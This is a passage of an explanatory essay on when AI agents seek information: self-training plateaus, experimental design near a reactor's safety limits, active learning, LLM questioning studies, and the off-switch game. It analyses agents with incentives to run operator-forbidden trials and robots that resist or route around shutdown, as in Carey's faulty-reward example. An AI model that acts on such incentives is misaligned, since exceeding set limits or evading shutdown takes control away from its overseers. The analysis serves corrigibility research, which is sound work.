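This is because somebody who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so Y and Z together carry as much information about X as Y alone. They also carry at least as much as Z alone, so Z can't carry more than Y. For example, the 80% catalyst test provides 0.28 bits about the catalyst. An agent can summarise the result, rephrase it or train a model on it, but nothing it makes from the result alone will carry more than 0.28 bits about the catalyst.

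*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to self-training, in which a language model writes questions, answers them, and trains on the answers it judges to be good. If the process uses no other signal about the target ability, each new version of the model has at most as much information about that ability as the previous version. External data or a check against true answers would provide such a signal.

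To measure how much new material each round of a real loop produced, they fitted a small language model to one round's questions and answers, then checked how much worse it predicted the next round's text. They ran the loop for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems. This information gain reached roughly zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4 before declining. The table shows results on 500 separate problems, with eight attempts at each.

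| Round | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.30 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 42.99 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

The paper is inconsistent about some details. It dates the decline to round 9, but accuracy had already fallen by almost five points at round 8. It first presents the run as R-Zero, a published self-training method, but its appendix describes a simpler loop and lists a separate R-Zero run that peaked at round 9. The general pattern doesn't depend on this run, because accuracy rose, levelled off and declined under all six self-training methods that Wang and colleagues followed. In each case, the information gain dropped to a low level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

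A better explanation for the decline than the data-processing inequality is that the model was training on solutions it already tended to produce, and so gradually lost its less common correct ones. The inequality can't explain the decline because it only sets an upper limit on information, which a model that stayed at its peak would also satisfy. It also doesn't strictly apply to the run in the table, since that loop checked answers against the true ones, which are an external signal.

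Zenil and colleagues show in a simpler setting why this can happen. A model that perfectly imitates its predecessor is identical to it, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement. In practice, each model learns from a finite sample. If it just copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, it loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the original diversity would be left after 100 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and they stress that keeping old data, correcting errors or selecting outputs by an independent standard can change the result.

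A new source of questions did help on this plateau. Wang and colleagues stopped one version of the loop when its information gain stayed low, then continued training with questions from public mathematics collections. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.55 to 55.67. The model still wrote and checked its own solutions, so the outside information was mainly the questions.

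*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), groups the sources of new training data into existing collections, interaction with an environment, and the model's own output. Under the inequality, only the first two can add information about the world. The survey also warns that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability in a domain, so a person can stop being a useful source, as the first sensor did.

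### When computation is enough

Self-training can raise benchmark scores even if it can't add information. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero raised the same model's average on the seven benchmarks from 42.58 to 48.94, although it normally takes the model's own most common answer as the correct one.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard information theory misses gains like this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, which became better than any human at board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing by playing, but AlphaZero's computing power was limited and it learned a great deal. "Epiplexity" is their measure of how much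 structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

But computation doesn't always produce something learnable. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps under three different rules. The rules are almost equally simple, and generating the data took the same amount of computation for each. With the first rule, the models learned the pattern quickly and had little more to learn. With the second, the results looked random and the models found no structure. With the third, the models kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure.

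Proof search by AI systems in 2026 is a good example of computation that does help. A model proposes proofs, and a separate program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. As Zenil and colleagues point out, the checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is, so the model can generate nearly all of its own training material without drifting into merely confirming its own outputs. The axioms already imply every theorem the system proves. An agent stuck on a proof may therefore need only more computation or a better search method.

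The checker's verdict is still an external signal, since the agent's own model did not produce it. But the agent can get as many verdicts as its compute allows, without experimenting on anything or asking anyone. The reactor agent has no equivalent. A checker can confirm that the agent has reasoned correctly from its records, but correct reasoning can't determine the yield at 190 degrees if those records don't. Zenil and colleagues draw the general distinction between computation, which gives an agent better access to the evidence it has, and observation, which changes that evidence.

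### Can the agent tell which plateau it is on?

An agent can test for some causes of a plateau without outside help. It can compute for longer on the same records, or fit a larger model to them. It can also leave out half the records and see whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, more records of the same kind probably won't improve them.

None of these tests would detect the sensor's bias. A thousand readings from the first sensor agree so well that their average looks accurate to about 0.03, but it is actually off by 0.5. The agent could discover this by checking the second sensor, but that already means using a new source, so an agent may have to gather information before it can tell whether it is missing some.

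Random-looking results are ambiguous too. A fixed rule determined every outcome in the second cellular automaton, but a model that couldn't work out the pattern couldn't distinguish it from irreducible noise.

An agent can also overestimate how thoroughly it has looked. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example that can be restated with valves. Suppose a warning light depends on some of three valves and comes on when an odd number of the valves it depends on are open. The agent opens valves 1 and 2 together and the light stays off. The light comes on with 1 and 3 open, and again with 2 and 3 open. The third test was useless because the first two already determined its result. The agent still can't tell whether the light depends on valves 1 and 2 or on valve 3 alone, but it could find out by opening valve 1 by itself.

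In that example the agent knows what kind of rule it is looking for, so it can work out when it has enough tests. Lu proves that no general procedure can give an agent the information it needs to do this for arbitrary programs. The proof concerns certainty in every possible case, and an agent can often accept a low error rate instead. But it shouldn't assume its error rate is low because its predictions have stopped changing. In one condition of Lu's experiments, learners that stopped using their teacher once their predictions were stable had too high an error rate in 193 of 600 trials.

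Self-training loops may be easier to diagnose. Wang and colleagues followed six loops, and stopping each one when its information gain stayed low would have raised the average final accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, close to the 47.15% possible by picking the best round with hindsight. But when a loop switched from mathematics to coding and the small model wasn't refitted, the warning came two rounds after the peak. A low reading also shows only that the loop has stopped producing new material, not which outside source would help.

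An agent that stops improving because it lacks data has a direct incentive to seek information. If the cause is poor search, it has this incentive when its records don't cover the better option. If its model is too small, it has the incentive when a larger model would need more data. An agent that is short of computation has no such incentive unless looking something up takes less computation than working it out. If only irreducible noise remains or the task is finished, any incentive comes from the agent's uncertainty about its situation.

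That uncertainty can justify a lot of searching. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that some improvement worth 5 points of yield exists. If it does, each search has a 20% chance of finding it, and each search uses resources equivalent to 0.1 points. The expected gain from the first search is 0.5 points. After nine failures, the agent gives the improvement a 12% chance of existing, and the expected gain from another search is still slightly above 0.1 points. After ten, it falls below 0.1 and the agent should stop. An agent that was already doing as well as possible would therefore search ten times and find nothing, and it would be right to do so given what it knew.

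The incentive fades in this example because every failure is evidence against the same possibility. If the agent instead has many unrelated sources to try, failing with one is little evidence about the others, and the incentive can last much longer. A sensible agent would probably start with permitted sources that take few resources to try. The longer its plateau lasts, the more likely the remaining sources are to need a lot of resources or to be ones its operators have forbidden, like the trial at 190 degrees.

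## Which experiments and questions would such an agent choose?

An agent with a reason to gather information still has to choose what to measure, try or ask. Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design, and Kirstine Smith published some of its first solutions in 1918. In simple cases, the best experiments lie at the limits of what the agent may do. This matters for safety because the same calculation shows how much the agent would gain if those limits were loosened.

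### Ten runs at the reactor

Suppose the yield changes with temperature along a straight line, and the reactor agent has ten runs to find out how steep the line is. Let x measure temperature so that 160 degrees is −1, 170 is 0 and 180 is 1. The yield of a run is then:

y = a + bx + noise

Here a is the yield at 170 degrees, b is the change in yield per 10 degrees, and the noise has variance σ².

Every design problem needs such a model, as Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, explain, because the agent has to predict what each candidate experiment might show before running any of them. From the model, statisticians derive the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the data depend on each unknown. For n runs on a straight line it is:

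F = (1/σ²) × [ n, Σx ; Σx, Σx² ]

The semicolon separates the two rows, and Σ means a sum over the runs. The inverse of F contains the variances of the least-squares estimates of a and b. If the temperatures average 170, Σx is zero and the variance of the slope estimate is σ²/Σx². The agent should therefore make Σx² as large as it can.

With the range from 160 to 180 degrees rescaled to run from −1 to 1, ten evenly spaced runs give Σx² = 4.07, so the slope's variance is 1/4.07 of the noise variance. Five runs at 160 and five at 180 give Σx² = 10, which lowers the slope's variance to 1/10 of the noise variance. The agent therefore gets a much more precise estimate of the slope from the same number of runs by testing only the two ends of the range.

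Comparing designs in general requires reducing F to one number. D-optimality uses the determinant, which for the straight line is (nΣx² − (Σx)²)/σ⁴. Maximising it minimises the size of the joint region of plausible values for the unknowns. With two unknowns that region is an ellipse, and its area is 36% smaller with five runs at each end than with even spacing. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimates. The two criteria can lead to different designs, but here the best design under either one places the runs at the ends.

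If the operators doubled the permitted range, to between 150 and 190 degrees, five runs at each new end would give Σx² = 40, which would cut the slope's variance by a further factor of four. The agent would need 40 runs inside the old range to match that precision, so the wider range would save 30 runs. If the operators allowed 190 degrees but kept the lower limit at 160, the agent would save 12 or 13 runs.

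*A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026) follows the standard formulation, in which the experimenter chooses from a feasible set of designs. A safety limit is a boundary of that set. The mathematics doesn't make an agent try to move the boundary, but an agent that can solve the problem for one boundary can also solve it for another and compare the answers. This is an inference from the mathematics, and researchers have not observed agents doing it with a reactor.

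### Expected information gain

When the response isn't linear in the unknowns, the Fisher matrix usually depends on their true values, so the agent has to guess those values before it can plan experiments to estimate them. Many criteria based on the matrix also assume that it has an inverse, but *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) points out that it may not have one when an experiment provides little information.

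In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure that averages over everything the agent thinks possible. For an experiment ξ with result y, the expected information gain about an unknown θ is:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and E averages the entropy left after each possible result. The same quantity can be written the other way round:

EIG(ξ) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

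In this form, the agent takes its uncertainty about the result and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain by 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who the person was, so that question is worth only 0.01 bits.

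The subtraction removes irreducible noise. An agent that just looked for unpredictable results would waste its time on coin flips.

*Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) notes that, when noise and beliefs are normally distributed, maximising the expected information gain about a straight line reduces to a version of D-optimality. So an agent that maximises information about the line will also take its measurements at the ends of the allowed range.

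### Bits and yield

*Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes Lindley, who meant the measure for experiments whose goal "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". But the reactor agent has to reach a decision. Suppose that after its ten runs it must operate at either 160 or 180 degrees. Before the runs, its belief about the slope b is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point of yield. The noise in each run also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The last column of the table gives the expected rise in yield from choosing the temperature after the runs instead of without them.

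| Runs | Slope variance ÷ noise variance | Bits about the slope | Expected rise in yield (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten evenly spaced, 160 to 180 | 1/4.07 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| Five at 160, five at 180 | 1/10 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| Five at 150, five at 190 | 1/40 | 2.68 | 0.79 |
| Perfect knowledge of the slope | 0 | No limit | 0.80 |

Experimenting outside the old limits gives the agent almost one extra bit of information but raises yield by only 0.03 points. The gain is small because the agent needs to know whether the line slopes up or down, and the permitted runs nearly always show which. *Revelation Control* (2026) states the general condition that finer information has decision value only if no policy based on the coarser information is already optimal.

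If the operators also let the agent run production at 150 or 190 degrees, the expected rise would be 1.58 points. Most of this agent's gain from a looser limit would come from production beyond it rather than from learning there. A ban that clearly covers production as well as trials therefore removes much of the reason to run a forbidden trial, because the agent couldn't use what it learned about 190 degrees. But these figures assume that the line stays straight outside the old range. An agent that suspects a sharp rise just beyond the limit, and expects to be allowed to run production there, would gain more from a trial there.

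*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that an observation's decision value exactly equals its information gain if the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Most agents have other tasks, and then the two measures can rank experiments in opposite orders.

For example, suppose the reactor agent can run only one of two tests. The first would reveal which of two nearly identical feed lines yields 0.01 points more, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the better one. The second would reveal whether the next batch of raw material is contaminated, which the agent thinks is 10% likely. A contaminated batch would reduce the yield by 20 points, and swapping the batch would reduce it by 3.

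The feed-line test provides a full bit but is worth only 0.005 points. The contamination test provides 0.47 bits but is worth 1.7 points, because it lets the agent swap the batch only when necessary, which reduces its average loss from 2 points, the loss from keeping the batch, to 0.3. An agent that maximised information would choose the feed-line test, although the contamination test is worth 340 times as much. The smaller the difference between the feed lines, the worse this choice becomes, and Tuisov proves there is no limit to how bad it can get. The reverse error has a limit, because when the stakes are bounded, an observation that carries very little information about what matters can't be worth much.

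### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning applies the same ideas to a learner that must spend resources to get labels, the correct answers attached to examples. Suppose an alarm sounds above some unknown temperature between 160 and 180 degrees, and the agent wants to find this threshold to within 0.02 degrees, a thousandth of the range. It tries 170 first. If the alarm sounds, the threshold is lower, so the agent tries 165 next; otherwise it tries 175. Each trial halves the remaining interval, so ten trials divide the range by 1,024.

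With randomly chosen temperatures, the agent would need about 1,000 trials. In general, if ε is the acceptable error, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) puts the number of random trials on the order of 1/ε, while the halving method needs only about log₂(1/ε). The advantage depends on choosing each trial after seeing the last result. Ten evenly spaced trials fixed in advance would narrow the threshold only to about a tenth of the range. The straight line offered no such advantage, because the best temperatures didn't depend on the yields.

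These trials are in the middle of the range, so the most informative experiment isn't always at a limit. Their drawback is that, on average, about half of them set off the alarm. An agent that moved up from 160 in steps of 0.02 degrees would set it off only once, but could need up to 1,000 trials. If crossing the threshold does damage, the search that takes the fewest trials can be the wrong one.

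For more complicated rules, a learner can query by disagreement. It keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far and asks only about examples on which those rules disagree. In the threshold case, these are the temperatures at which the alarm might or might not sound. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes a problem as easy if good rules disagree on only a small fraction of examples.

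Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, chooses the example with the highest expected information gain, calculated with the second version of Lindley's formula. It favors examples for which the candidate rules make confident but conflicting predictions. If every rule predicts a fifty-fifty chance, the result is noise under all of them, so BALD gives the example no value.

Choosing which points to label doesn't always help much. In the 2000s the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta described a case with points on a circle, where the learner knows only that a straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones. Suppose there are 1,000 points and the line cuts off either one positive point or none. Each negative label rules out one possible line and gives no information about the other points. If the line cuts off none, the learner has to check all 1,000, whatever order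 it chooses.

Theorists have several ways to measure how much an agent gains by choosing which examples to have labeled. According to *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024), when some candidate rule fits perfectly, the number of labels needed grows roughly as a "disagreement coefficient" multiplied by log(1/ε), where ε is the target error rate. The coefficient compares the error rate of the remaining rules with the share of examples on which they disagree. It can be as large as 1/ε, which cancels the advantage over labeling random examples. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses the "star number", the size of the largest set of points where some rule's label for any one point can be changed, by switching to another candidate rule, without changing the labels of the others. It is 2 for thresholds and has no upper limit for lines that separate points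 on a circle.

Noise can also remove the advantage of active learning. *Activized Learning* (2011) constructs a noisy problem in which a learner given randomly chosen examples needs on the order of 1/ε labels, and no active learner improves on that order. *Auditing* (2013) finds a similar barrier for rectangular rules, such as "temperature between these two values and moisture between those two", when no such rule fits the data perfectly and the examples can come from any distribution.

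A reactor agent stuck because of a rare fault may be in Dasgupta's situation if it can only test one component at a time. It could do much better with a source that answers a different type of question, such as an engineer who can halve the possibilities with one answer by saying which half of the plant contains the fault.

### Planning, wrong models and stopping

Many of these methods are greedy, meaning they choose whatever looks best for the next step alone. This works well for finding a threshold but can fail completely when an experiment has two stages. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) studies agents that can't tell two accounts of their environment apart while they keep behaving as before.

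In one of its test environments, the agent chooses between levers, and the two accounts make different predictions only after the agent pulls one particular lever and then another. Neither pull is informative alone, so every first action has an expected information gain of zero. The greedy rule therefore can't rank the first actions and never finds the sequence. A planner that scored whole sequences found it without being told what to look for.

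An agent can also choose the wrong experiments because its model is wrong. Suppose the yield is 82% at 170 degrees and 79% at both 160 and 180. An agent that assumes a straight line will run five trials at each end, get about 79% from both, and conclude that temperature makes no difference. Evenly spaced trials would have revealed the peak, though they give a worse estimate when the relationship is a straight line. An agent that allowed for a simple curve would run about a third of its trials in the middle and a third at each end.

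The choice of measure also affects when an agent stops. In the straight-line example, going from ten runs at the limits to twenty adds 0.47 bits of information about the slope but only 0.018 points of expected yield. An agent maximizing yield should skip the extra runs if the resources they use are worth more than that gain. The total information grows without limit as runs are added, but the gain in yield can't exceed 0.80 points, so an agent rewarded only for information could keep experimenting long after the results had stopped being useful.

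Designers can score a clarifying question by its expected information gain minus a penalty for getting an answer, as *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) does. Someone then has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. Tuisov distinguishes three rules for when to stop computing: when a fixed budget runs out, when further computation isn't worth the resources it would use, or only when the answer is provably right. An agent under the last rule may continue for much longer. Tuisov's theory leaves out any step that changes the outside world, so designers can't use it to decide when to stop running real trials.

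### Language models that choose their questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested whether these calculations improve the questions that language models ask. Their method, BED-LLM, first has a model list hypotheses and discards those that contradict earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how it would answer each question under each remaining hypothesis. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

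The main test was the game of 20 Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. A separate copy of the model knew the target and answered the questions. The table shows the final success rates of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three categories.

| How the questioner chose | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| The model simply asked a question | 30.3 |
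| The model reasoned in writing, then asked | 39.5 |
| The model picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 38.6 |
| Most even split of the possibilities | 55.4 |
| Most uncertain answer | 57.6 |
| Full BED-LLM | 70.7 |
| BED-LLM without discarding contradictory possibilities | 26.8 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where a correct formula applied to bad beliefs did slightly worse than just letting the model ask. The models often proposed answers that earlier replies had ruled out, and became too confident too early. A questioner therefore has to keep track of what it knows to work out what it still needs to learn.

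The advantage remained when a different model gave the answers. In a second test, the questioner had five questions to learn the taste in films of each of 200 simulated users. BED-LLM's recommendations received somewhat higher ratings, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. Another language model played each user and gave the ratings, so neither test measures how well the method works with people.

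BED-LLM needs many calls to the model for every question. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, instead trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, to ask informative questions. They rewarded such questions as well as correct guesses in 20 Questions. The training set had 1,000 targets in 20 categories, and the tests used animals and plants, neither of which was in the training set.

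Success on animals rose from 7.6% to 21.0% for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 35.0% to 39.2% for the one with 14 billion. The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. In this study, BED-LLM did better than the trained models on plants but reduced the larger model's success on animals to 26.4%. Choudhury and colleagues had never seen BED-LLM lower success, so its benefit may depend on the model and on how it is implemented.

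Hartmann and colleagues then tested the trained models on MediQ, a simulated medical interview in which the model decides when it has asked enough to make a diagnosis. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, and its share of wrong commitments rose from 20.7% to 22.2%. Hartmann and colleagues describe the smaller model's result as good transfer, but the changes are small, and wrong commitments became less common in one model and more common in the other.

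Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. Their teacher was a small Bayesian program that tracked its beliefs exactly or almost exactly and always asked the question with the highest expected information gain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy the teacher's questions and, in most versions, to write down its beliefs as well.

Li and colleagues used three tasks. In one, the model had 18 queries to work out three hidden logic circuits. In another, it asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommended one the user hadn't seen. In the last, it guessed a secret five-letter word from coloured clues. They also trained models on two of the tasks and tested them on the third.

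| Task | Before training | Trained on this task | Trained on the other two | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits solved | 0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3% | 35% | 3% | 41% |
| Average attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 30.0 | 2.3 |

Good questions accounted for much of the gain. On the circuit puzzles, a model that copied only the teacher's questions and final answers solved 92%, against 50% for one whose teacher had asked at random. But good questions weren't enough for the films, because a model trained without written beliefs couldn't use some of the information it had gathered. It recommended the best film only 8.5% of the time, although an exact calculation from the same questions and answers would have found it 30.5% of the time.

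Almost none of the gains from training carried over to a new task. After training on the other two tasks, the model asked queries that were enough to identify the circuit in only 5% of puzzles, compared with 46% for the untrained model under the same prompts. Li and colleagues also had models pick the most informative of eight possible queries. Training on two tasks did not reliably improve these choices on the third. On the circuits, the trained model favoured queries with most of the inputs switched on, an approach that worked for the first queries in the other tasks but not for the circuits.

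The models in this experiment learned procedures for particular games. A drive to seek information would have to appear in tasks they had never practised, and it did not. However, the experiment used one small model and only two training tasks at a time, so broader training might produce a more general skill.

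## When does an agent do best by asking a human?

The engineer can give the agent facts about the reactor, but people also know what they want, which no sensor measures. Suppose the agent finds a setting that raises the yield but wears out a pump twice as fast. If nobody has told the agent how the operators weigh yield against pump wear, it can't tell from the plant's records which setting is better, so it has a reason to ask.

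Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this kind of uncertainty in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and get the same reward. Only the human knows which of several possible reward functions is the true one, but both know the initial probability of each. Both therefore gain when the robot learns what the human wants, so neither learning nor teaching needs a separate reward.

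The best strategy in these games is hard to compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the games exactly, but only where a single step can remove the robot's uncertainty. For a version in which both players learn over many rounds, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms whose payoff approaches at least 63% of the best possible. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

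### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot that doesn't know how much an action is worth to the human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 2 on average. If the human always knows which case it is, waiting yields 6 on average, because the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving its off switch working. It has no reason to stop the human from pressing the switch, because the human does so only when the action would be bad by the robot's own standard.

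This is Good's theorem again, with the human's decision as the free observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For this to hold, the human's choice has to depend on the action's value. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would only give it a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and doing nothing.

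People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, the value of waiting is:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, so the robot no longer gains by waiting. The robot's own error rate is also 40%, because acting would be wrong that often. In general, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, asking no longer helps once the human's error rate reaches the agent's own.

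When a bad action would lose much more than a good one would gain, an agent can do better by asking a human who is much less reliable than itself. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an action will gain 10, but otherwise it will lose 100. Acting without asking yields 4.5 on average. Asking and following the human's answer yields 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the human's error rate. The agent should therefore ask any human who errs less than about 34% of the time, even though its own error rate is only 5%. Most of the human's mistakes block good actions, which forgoes a gain of 10 each time, while a correct veto avoids a loss of 100.

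These figures assume that the human's answer is final. If the answer were only advice, a human with an error rate of 45% would be useless but harmless in the original example, because the robot could ignore the answer. But when the human controls the off switch, waiting yields 1.5 and acting yields 2, so a robot that maximises expected utility would give up as much as 0.5 to get around the switch.

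### Confidence and the price of an answer

A more confident agent has less to gain by asking. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is worth +10 rather than −10, acting yields 8 on average, and asking a perfect judge first raises that only to 9. If the robot is 99% sure, asking adds only 0.1.

The calculation uses the agent's own probabilities, so unjustified confidence has the same effect. Suppose the robot is 90% sure, but actions like this turn out well only 60% of the time, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting yields 8 and waiting yields 7, so it acts. In fact, acting yields 2 and waiting yields 4.

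Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the agent's belief about the payoff as a normal distribution. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, deferring to a perfect judge adds 3.07 to the expected payoff. With a standard deviation of 5 it adds 1.15, and with a standard deviation of 1 it adds less than 0.01. They then assume a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find that the incentive to defer weakens as the human becomes less reliable. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should have no incentive to let the toddler switch it off.

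To fix this, designers want an agent that is as uncertain as its evidence warrants, not one that is as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use. But some uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its switch alone when the human is fallible, in the version of the game that *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses.

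Answering a question also takes a person's time. If each question lowers utility by 1 unit, the robot in the first example should stop consulting even a perfect judge once it is more than 90% sure. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up each mug or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but nearly useless, so a robot following the best policy sometimes acts on an uncertain guess without asking.

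The same post shows that the result can fail when the game is repeated. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the human responds to the robot's first proposed action by ordering it to switch off. The robot learns that this action was bad, but another might be good, so it does better to stay on and propose something else than to lose the 99 remaining chances. The post's remedy is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. With that answer available, an order to switch off implies that no other action is worth proposing either, so a robot that trusts the human has no reason to resist it.

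### Carey's objection

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's model of the human's goals has no serious mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one wrong sign in the reward function can remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of games, a programming error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it expects the risky action to be worth at least 2 either way. No answer could change its choice, so the human's advice is worth nothing to it.

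In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the human's average by 2.5. The human never gains more than 2 in a game, so the average is negative whatever the human recommends. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it.

Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders helps. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will take that route. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

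In a scheme that Carey attributes to Milli and colleagues, the robot tests its model before trusting it. It starts by obeying the human and checks how well the model predicts the orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey shows that this test can fail, using the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. The robot sees the human choose "the action" every time, scores its model as perfect, and then performs the bad version.

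In the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a commenter argues that human error does little harm if the robot knows exactly how the human errs, so the real problem is a wrong model of the human. A reply defending the post agrees that nobody will ever remove all such mistakes, and favours systems that stay uncertain about which model of the human is right. The post also notes that the disobedient robots in its examples mostly pause and wait for more information, which is a fairly mild failure. That is true of those robots, but Carey's faulty robot goes straight to the outcome worth −50.

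Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead makes deference a separate objective, ranked so far above the task that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The agent then doesn't need to be uncertain to defer, but it also obeys a human who is wrong more often than the agent is. In the original example, if the human were wrong 45% of the time, the agent would get 1.5 instead of 2. That loss seems reasonable for a safety measure, though designers still have to specify deference correctly.

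*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related dispute that doesn't depend on a programming error. Two AI safety organisations, MIRI and Stuart Russell's group CHAI, disagree about agents that have finished learning from people. It opens with a joke about an AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has a reason to ask people which colour they like, but not whether they want paperclips. Once it has learned everything it thinks people can tell it, it has no reason to ask them anything, which would be harmless if what it had learned were true.

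Carey's example shows that an agent asks only about what its designers left uncertain, and they may have fixed something they should have left uncertain. It doesn't show that uncertainty makes agents worse, since a robot with a fixed goal and the same wrong sign would also take the risky action.

### Asking before an irreparable mistake

The agent in the off-switch game knows the odds, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings may not, and learning them by trial and error can permanently lower its rewards. Suppose one of two unmarked levers brings high rewards forever and the other brings low rewards forever. An agent that can learn which is which only by pulling them risks getting low rewards forever from its first pull.

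In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor, a person or system whose guidance it can take as safe. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what it would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, with catastrophe defined as any irreparable harm. The agent never observes this probability.

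The payoffs multiply across rounds because the agent has to survive every one. A low average risk is therefore not enough: if each action is 99.9% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 actions. The theorems concern the gap between the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds and the agent's. The aim is for that gap to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

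The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor chose 175 degrees when the raw material held 5% moisture, 175 should be nearly as good a choice at 5.1%.

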